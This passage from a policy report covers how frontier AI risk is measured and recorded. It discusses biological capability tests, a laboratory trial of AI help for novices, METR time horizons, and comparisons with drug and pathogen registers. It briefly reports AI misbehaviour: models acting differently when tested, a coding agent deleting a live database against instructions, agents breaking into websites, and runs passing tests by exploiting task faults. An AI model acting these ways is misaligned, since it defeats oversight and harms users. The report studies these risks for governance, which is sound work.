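The three companies more or less agree on this example, but they differ on less extreme cases. If the model could only help the graduate make a toxin that might poison a household, OpenAI's "known biological threat" would arguably cover it, but CB-1 would not, because the weapon lacks the potential for catastrophe. OpenAI also measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A company that used today's internet as its baseline would find a smaller gain from the same model, because the internet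 now includes other AI models.

The definitions also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, reports that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. The threshold previously concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires that the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped an expert team without being able to replace such a specialist could have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

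AI companies that report the same danger differ in how much they tell the public about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on an online forum, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that they had responded with safeguards. According to the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards worked, Google DeepMind gave almost no information, and xAI wrote that it had "filters" without explaining what they were.

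### What the biological tests measure

Ho and Berg, who work at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biological-risk tests that eight developers had published by June 2025. The most common type was the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three appeared most often:

- The Virology Capabilities Test asks about faults in laboratory procedures, often with photographs. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.
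- LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. In one part, its designers insert errors into published procedures and ask the model to find them.
- The biology and chemistry parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy use multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz.

By mid-2025, models had saturated the last two, scoring so close to the maximum that the results could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. On most public biology benchmarks, they had gone from below human experts in early 2023 to above them. A model that fails such a test is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but one that scores highly may still be no use to a beginner who has contaminated his cells and can't tell. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents the same problem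 from a chief executive's position, noting that sceptics can dismiss a top score in a Biology Olympiad as something anyone could have looked up.

Outsiders could not judge many of the other tests. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its danger lines at a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%. Ho and Berg point out that this makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not say in the report whether they could. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores would not.

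The amount of testing also varied. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its joint release of o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though xAI has since published some. Companies seldom ran each other's private tests, so nobody could say how one company's model would have done on another's tests.

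Ho and Berg conclude that the tests showed models could plausibly help amateurs make biological weapons, but did not give strong evidence that they could. The evidence was too weak to estimate the risk, but they think Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

### The 153-person laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

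A computer randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the study was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the samples did not know which group each came from.

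Hong and colleagues declared in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded in growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded in growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

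The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The AI group's lead with the cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but met it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step but one.

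Models helped most when participants needed step-by-step instructions. They did badly on the DNA task, often recommending the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI became less convinced of its value, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

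So few people finished the trial that it had little power to detect a difference, and it therefore does not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (somewhat less likely) to 2.62. A government could conclude that AI gives modest help at most, or that it may more than double the chance of success.

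The trial may overstate the danger, because the tasks were simplified and the participants had a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to acquire without attracting attention. It may also understate the danger, because an attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and learn to question a model better than these students did (40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine). The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but, according to Hong and colleagues, no authority over the design.

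The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls the difference between test results and what happens in use the "evaluation gap". The laboratory trial is a good example, since the same models had beaten experts on written biology tests. But tests can also understate the danger. Bengio and his colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave better during tests than it does afterwards.

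### Comparing results between testers

Measurements can differ even when the tester and the model stay the same. METR, an American non-profit, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it measured: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours.

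The three measurements equal a day and a half, nearly two weeks, and almost seven weeks of work, at 40 hours a week. If a regulator required extra safeguards at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under all but the lowest measurement. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The curve shows how such differences can arise. Suppose a model's success rate falls by ten percentage points each time the task doubles in length. If the testers count runs in which the model passes by exploiting a fault in the task, and this adds 20 points to the success rate at every length, then the task length at which the model succeeds half the time doubles twice. The horizon becomes four times as long, with no change in the model and no error in the arithmetic.

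A shared standard could at least require testers to state such choices. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. *STREAM* lists what developers should disclose about a test's coverage, how they ran it and how the results affected decisions. These disclosures would let readers see why two results differ, but would not make the results match.

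Safeguards need measuring as well, and there the practice is even less settled. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the absence of any agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. GovAI makes seven recommendations to developers and those who evaluate them:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, for each kind of biological risk, and how often they block harmless questions.
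2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and what the model can do once they have.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, because a public app and a service for businesses may have different ones.
4. Specify how safeguards must become stricter as a model becomes more helpful within the same danger level.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
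6. Give vetted scientists access to abilities that the public version blocks.
7. Add other oversight where those scientists get looser restrictions.

GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would be defined by the kind of attacker a set of protections can withstand. These would resemble biosafety levels more closely than High or CB-1 do, because biosafety levels grade the containment rather than the biological agent.

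Governments have begun to compare methods directly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects their testing bodies. At its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would dispute these principles, and only reproducibility comes close to something a second laboratory could check.

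The network's joint tests are more concrete. One examined whether models follow their safety rules in languages other than English. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test and that Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. According to the network's technical report, the testers gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The safeguards varied with the language. An AI system marked the answers, and when people checked its marks, they found that its reliability also varied with the language. Unreliable marking is a problem for anyone who wants one test for the whole world, because automatic marking makes large tests affordable.

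### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Even with a reliable measurement of danger, a company needs a rule for how strong its safeguards must be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting this rule with pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the share of certain tasks that a model can do. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of protection, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. Under the framework, when the risk indicator reaches a set value, the company must bring the control indicator to a matching value or stop development until it can.

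The matching value depends on how much risk is tolerable, which Campos and colleagues think regulators should decide. For any level of tolerable risk and any value of the risk indicator, there is a minimum value for the control indicator. In a simple case, the yearly risk is roughly:

R ≈ N × p × (1 − c)

N is the number of serious attempts to misuse the model in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds if nothing stops it, and c is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. Suppose that society will tolerate a yearly risk of 0.1% and that there are 200 attempts a year. All the figures here are invented:

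| | Present model | Stronger successor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk indicator: share of expert-chosen virology tasks it can do | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that one unhindered attempt succeeds (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Yearly risk without safeguards | 2% | 10% |
| Control indicator: share of attempts the safeguards must stop (c) | 95% | 99% |

The successor does a third more tasks than the present model, but its safeguards can let through only one-fifth the share of attempts.

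The second row, which converts a test score into a probability, is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts. For cyberattacks, for example, they would ask experts which task a model must be able to do before a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company rises by ten percentage points. Scores on a test built from such tasks would have a meaning outside the test, which most benchmark scores lack.

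The answer still depends on the guesses. If there were 2,000 attempts a year instead of 200, the safeguards for the present model would have to stop 99.5% of them. The control indicator can also mislead, because a filter that blocks 95% of *prompts* does not stop 95% of *attempts*. Someone who tries 50 different wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. But a company that fills in the table has to publish, or at least write down, its estimates of N and p, which it can keep hidden if it only reports a level such as High or CB-1.

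### Capability levels as a guide to risk

Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds leave out much of what determines risk, and this applies to all the company levels. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a related case about biology. It calls for more precise accounts of how a model would lead to physical harm, and for experiments with proper controls in realistic conditions. Someone making a biological weapon needs premises, equipment, materials and practical skill. If these are the main obstacles, a model could rise through every level with little change in the danger.

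The 2020 change in biosafety supports the objection. WHO gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The virus stays in risk group 4 either way because it is just as deadly. A model's danger level has the same limitation, since CB-1 applies equally to a model on a public website and to the same model on a locked computer in a vaccine laboratory.

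Defenders of capability tests reply that these tests provide evidence in time to be useful. A developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, whereas the trial in Cambridge took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published it about six months after the last session, when the models were out of date. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that laboratory trials would be the strongest evidence but argues that capability tests have an important place below them. SecureBio is the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The point about time is still sound, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot take them back.

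Biologists kept using risk groups after acknowledging that a microbe's group is not the same as the risk it poses. In 2004 WHO called the list of groups one of the most helpful tools for a risk assessment, and in 2020 it still told laboratories to start with the microbe's properties before considering the procedure, the staff and the building. Capability levels are most useful in the same way, as an early, easily obtained sign that a fuller assessment is due. The three companies' levels already serve that purpose tolerably well, since all three companies would react to a model that could guide a novice to a known weapon. But the levels are a poor measure of danger to the public, and a regulator who compared "High" at one company with "CB-1" at another would learn very little about which product was more likely to lead to an attack.

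## Risk registers and lists of hazards

A danger level such as "High" or CB-1 is only a small part of what a risk register records. European drug companies keep something close to a register for each new medicine, and the British government has one for national emergencies. Biologists mostly rely on simpler lists of dangerous microbes, some of which are legally binding. Frontier AI has a huge public catalogue of risks and several short lists that largely agree on the categories of risk, but most of the other information a register would record is missing or guesswork.

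### The risk management plan for a medicine

A company that applies to sell a new medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan. At its core is a list of safety concerns under three headings. An "important identified risk" is a harm that good evidence links to the medicine. An "important potential risk" is one that the company has some reason to suspect but has not confirmed. "Missing information" covers gaps in knowledge, such as whether the medicine is safe in pregnancy. Pfizer and BioNTech's first plan for their COVID-19 vaccine, from December 2020, included these entries:

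| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Important identified risk | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction |
| Important potential risk | Worse COVID-19 in people who catch it after vaccination |
| Missing information | Use in pregnancy, use in people with weakened immune systems, long-term safety |

For each concern, the company sets out how it will learn more and how it will reduce the risk. Pfizer and BioNTech advised clinics to watch people for at least 15 minutes after the injection in case of an allergic reaction, and planned studies of pregnant women. In July 2021 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause inflammation of the heart muscle. The companies then added this as an identified risk, which the first plan had not listed under any heading.

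In the plan, companies report how often a side effect occurred in trials if they know, and otherwise record the uncertainty. They do not multiply likelihood by impact. The licence holder is responsible for every entry, and regulators can order changes to the plan and penalise a company that neglects it.

### Lists of dangerous microbes

The US government keeps a list of about 60 "select agents", which are microbes and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus must register with the government, have its staff pass an FBI check, get approval before sending the virus to another laboratory, and report any loss or release immediately. Anyone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. The most dangerous agents are in "Tier 1", which requires stricter security and continuing checks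 on staff.

The US health department decides which agents to list as threats to people by considering how badly each one harms them, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The responsible departments must review the list at least every two years.

WHO's list of priority pathogens is instead meant to direct research towards microbes that could cause epidemics, and it places no legal duties on laboratories. For the 2024 edition, more than 200 scientists evaluated 1,652 pathogens. They also recommended studying whole families of viruses, because the next epidemic may come from a virus that nobody has yet identified.

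The two lists differ because they serve different purposes. Zika virus is on WHO's list because it can cause epidemics, but it is not a select agent. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is a select agent because someone could use it as a weapon. It cannot spread from person to person, so it is not on WHO's list of epidemic threats.

### National registers

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment. The 2023 edition lists 89 risks, from pandemics to the failure of the electricity grid. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. A likelihood score of 1 means below 0.2%, and a 5 means above 25%. A pandemic has a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years and a "catastrophic" impact. On the scale for deaths, "catastrophic" means more than 1,000, so the nerve agent attack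 that killed 60 people in the earlier example would be "moderate".

The 2023 edition lists AI among its "chronic risks", long-term problems that the government describes but does not score. AI can still worsen scored risks, such as a cyberattack on hospitals.

Governments and companies use risk registers to make different decisions. A drug company can eliminate the risk of a medicine by withdrawing it. A government has no equivalent way to eliminate the risk of a pandemic, so it uses its register to plan hospital beds and stockpiles, and makes a department responsible for each risk. A register for a whole industry would have to support both kinds of decision, using details that only the companies have.

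### Whether medicine or biology has a worldwide register

Neither medicine nor biology has a single worldwide risk register. In medicine, countries share a format. The three headings in the European plan follow a 2004 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which developed MedDRA, and Japan uses them too. Each regulator still makes its own decision about each medicine, and the United States requires a separate risk programme only for some drugs.

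In biology, about 40 countries belong to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which members agree on which microbes, toxins and equipment to put under export controls. The group's lists have legal force only because each member writes them into its own law. The Biological Weapons Convention bans any microbe or toxin held without a peaceful justification, so it has no list of microbes. The closest equivalent to a worldwide list with legal force is in the International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human influenza.

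A single worldwide register for AI would therefore go beyond anything in medicine or biology. A fairer test is whether frontier AI has a shared format for recording risks, or a common list that governments have made binding.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, a free database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers copy each risk from published lists into a spreadsheet. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. MIT IDE, the university's research group on the digital economy, reported that the original collection had 777 risks from 43 frameworks in 2024.

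The repository grew because the researchers read more documents, including nine for the version that MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced. Many documents describe the same danger in different words, so the growth does not mean that AI became twice as dangerous. The repository is useful because it brings these documents together. In 2024 even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory.

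The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains how the database works. Each entry gives its source's title and authors, with a quotation and page number, and the researchers classify it in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. For example, a criminal using a released model to attack a hospital's computers is a human-caused, intentional, post-deployment risk, and it belongs to subdomain 4.3, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

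These classifications fill the register columns for cause and category. To help fill some of the others, members of the same team surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged how likely each of the 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm by 2030, who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

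"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. For the category that covers cyberattacks and weapons, they put the chance at 21%, or 12% with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

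Saeri and colleagues caution, with good reason, that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. No risk fell below 5% even with the safeguards, although the 24 include exposure to toxic content, which seems very unlikely to kill a million people. Experts may have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, as around 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

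The answers about responsibility were more consistent. For most risks, the experts assigned high responsibility to both developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. These answers are still too vague for a register's owner column, because "developers and governments" includes hundreds of organisations.

### Which risks are on which list

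Several organisations have drawn up much shorter lists. One of the older ones, NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, has 12 headings that range from weapons information to intellectual property. It predates the agents of 2026 and has no heading for loss of control.

The EU Code of Practice names four risks that every company that signs it must assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy based mainly on the Code, describes them as follows:

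- Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for example by making them easier for unskilled attackers.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include accidents as well as attacks.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

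Companies also choose which risks their own frameworks cover. In April 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was broader and included harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, while Anthropic assessed cyberattacks without one.

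In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, named five priority threats. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* lists them as cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment (when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend), loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, lists four similar risks that appear in both American and Chinese documents: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. The article presents these as risks "nobody disputes", but also describes the fourth as the most debated.

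| Risk | MIT | NIST, 2024 | EU Code's four | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Turing Institute | US–China overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | In part | Yes |
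| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Job losses | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI is marked "in part" for loss of control because it lists self-improvement, which is only one way people might lose control of a model. Similarly, the Turing Institute's "democratic instability" category covers only some kinds of manipulation. The Code also requires companies to consider other serious risks their models create, so a "no" in the Code's column does not mean they can ignore that risk.

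Every list includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and most also include manipulation and loss of control. The compilers agree on which hazards to worry about, though some of that agreement comes from reading one another's work. They do not agree on how much risk is acceptable.

Longer frameworks divide the risks differently. According to the World Internet Conference, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, distinguishes "endogenous", "application" and "derivative" risks, which are roughly those within the technology, in its use and in its wider effects. The conference's report instead groups risks by their impact, in five areas.

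Translating between these schemes can be hard. In July 2025, for example, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. In the conference's scheme, this fits best under critical system risks. In the MIT scheme, it could be classified as a lack of reliability or as an AI system acting against its user's goals, depending on why the agent did it. It would count as loss of control under the EU Code only if that category were read broadly, since the company could still shut the agent down.

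CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project with MIT that has matched over 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents to common taxonomies. A regulator could use the matches to find rules that cover the same risk under different names, much as MedDRA groups "queasy" and "sick to the stomach" together.

### A register row for an AI-assisted cyberattack

Suppose the British government wanted to add this risk to a register: within a year, a criminal group uses a frontier model to break into a hospital network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. The row might look like this:

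| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model finds a flaw in the software and does much of the work of the attack | Good evidence that attackers use models this way |
| Likelihood | Unknown | Any percentage would be a guess |
| Severity | Thousands of cancelled appointments, possibly deaths | Evidence from attacks without AI; a guess about what AI adds |
| Controls | Filters, account bans, identity checks, offline backups | Evidence that these exist, little on how many attacks they stop |
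| Warning indicator | Share of difficult hacking tasks that a model can do | Measurable, but with an uncertain link to real attacks |
| Owner | The developer, software maker, hospital or government | Undecided |
| Next review | In six months, or before a more capable model is released | A choice |

Some of the evidence about causes comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. To write a fuller entry, the government could borrow from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including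 cyberattacks.

Likelihood is much harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, but judge that AI probably played a limited part in such increases, secondary to other causes. Better detection can also make attacks look more common. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". That figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, many of which might have attacked anyway. The 21% figure from the Delphi survey can't be used instead, because it combines cyberattacks with weapons and concerns a far larger catastrophe.

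To estimate severity, the government could start with earlier attacks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which did not use frontier AI, led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments in England's health service and cost it an estimated £92 million. A frontier model might help criminals attack more hospitals at once, or help hospitals fix their software before an attack. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

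The controls include blocking suspicious requests and banning accounts, but criminals can avoid both by running a capable open-weight model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see them. The indicator could come from METR's example policy, which tightens safeguards when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. METR offers this threshold as an illustration and warns that the accompanying safeguards may not be enough.

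The missing likelihood estimates reflect a wider shortage of data. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are "remains limited". AISI, Britain's AI testing institute, reports in *Navigating the uncharted* that it lacks reliable evidence on how different sectors use advanced AI and what effects this has.

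Counts of reported incidents cannot fill the gap. The number in Stanford University's AI Index rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but there is no matching figure for the growth in AI use. A drug regulator that knows roughly how many doses patients received can estimate harms per million doses. AI companies have comparable usage figures but seldom publish them in enough detail for outsiders to do the same. Ziosi and colleagues add that incident databases have incompatible fields, which makes it difficult to combine them or to link a harm to the failure of a particular safeguard.

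Readers can also mistake an empty likelihood box for a sign that the risk is low. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies the habit of treating sparse or missing data as a sign that no harm occurred. Its remedies include grading the evidence and giving no estimate when the evidence is too weak. A register with a "basis" column, like the one above, would do both.

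### Orphan risks

Emotional dependence on chatbots is in the MIT repository and NIST's profile but on none of the short lists. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, calls a neglected risk of this kind an "orphan risk". His *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that a risk tends to stay in a company's framework if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and managing it does not put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage.

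His main example is persuasion. It was one of the four categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and had its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 because it did not fit a framework aimed at preventing what the company defines as "severe harm". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, a new document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements.

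Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely. The law had changed, and with it the list. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it the "safety differential". (The paper is a preprint, and Maynard rewrote it from a version drafted with Anthropic's Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies he compares.)

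OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion had some merit. European risk management plans for drugs also leave out minor side effects, because a list of everything would distract from the dangers that need action. OpenAI still addressed persuasion outside its framework, but it no longer had a published threshold or a response fixed in advance, so outsiders could no longer check whether it had kept a promise. Google DeepMind does include manipulation in its framework, but that version appeared two months after the EU Code, so it is hard to know what the company would have done without the Code.

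Emotional dependence is arguably a better example of an orphan, because it has not returned. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. Such harm builds slowly and would not cause thousands of deaths in one event. In the Delphi survey, overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for severity. A list that starts from severity will leave it out, even though many experts worry about it.

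European risk management plans for drugs have a "missing information" heading, which helps keep companies from leaving out risks they have no data on. If a lack of data on pregnant women could matter to patients, for example, the company must list it. An AI company with the same duty would have to list users' emotional dependence as something it does not yet understand, name a person responsible and explain how it will find out more.

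### Whether a register needs likelihoods

A more basic objection is that nobody can know the likelihoods, so a register would only make guesses look scientific. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) compares building frontier AI with building a bridge. A bridge collapse may kill people, but not a billion, and engineers can estimate the limits of success and failure fairly well. Leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction, and experts disagree heavily about how bad the outcome could be. On this view, a register could not put an upper limit on severity either.

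In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) respond to the uncertainty by adapting a structured method that engineers use for nuclear power stations. Assessors trace the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimate the risk along each one. Wisakanto and colleagues object that current AI assessments often test only selected dangers and leave their assumptions undocumented. Their method would not make the estimates accurate, but a critic could see which steps were guesses and dispute them. Joe Rogero is an author of both papers, and their positions are compatible, because someone can distrust a company's confidence and still want its assumptions in writing.

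Lists of pathogens suggest that some decisions don't require estimates of probability. The US government requires a laboratory that holds Ebola virus to register because of how much harm the virus could do, how it spreads and whether treatment exists. It does not first estimate the chance that someone will steal the virus from that laboratory. A government could likewise require every frontier developer to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, on the grounds that the harm could be very great and that models already have some of the relevant abilities.

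This reply works for deciding which dangers deserve attention, but less well for deciding how much to spend on each, because a government with a limited budget has to compare a cyberattack on hospitals with a flood or a pandemic. The British register uses wide ranges, and its 5% to 25% band would include both the Delphi estimate of 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and the 12% estimate with safeguards. But the lower forecasts from the tournaments would fall in the bottom two bands, so even wide ranges do not help much until forecasters agree on which catastrophe to forecast.

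A list with legal force also needs a way to tell whether a listed item is present. A laboratory can sequence a sample to learn whether it contains Ebola virus. For an AI model, the item would be an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, and developers often cannot tell from the available tests whether a model has it. Governments could still attach duties to a short list now, but they would have to take effect when a developer cannot rule out a listed ability, as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards did for Claude Opus 4.

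## Reporting incidents and near misses

Much of the information missing from an AI risk register would normally come from reports of past incidents. Drug companies must report serious reactions to their medicines within days, and governments must report dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours. Frontier AI developers have had similar duties in Europe since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. But the American state laws mostly apply only after a death or injury. They did not clearly cover either of the best-known incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and into the AI company Hugging Face.

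### How a drug reaction reaches a regulator

Suppose a woman in a trial of a new arthritis drug develops liver failure. The doctor running the trial must tell the company sponsoring it, usually within 24 hours. The company must then report the case to the regulator if the reaction was serious, the drug may have caused it, and it was unexpected, meaning that the trial's safety documents did not already list it. The company has 7 days to report if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, as liver failure is, and 15 days otherwise.

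The company needs only a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible, not proof. The reporting period starts when the company first learns of the case. If some details are missing on day 7, the company sends what it has and adds the rest within another eight days.

Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report a suspected reaction to the regulator or the manufacturer. Their reports are voluntary in most countries, but the manufacturer must by law pass on those it receives. In the EU, it must do so within 15 days for a serious reaction and 90 days for any other. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, a person reporting, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction.

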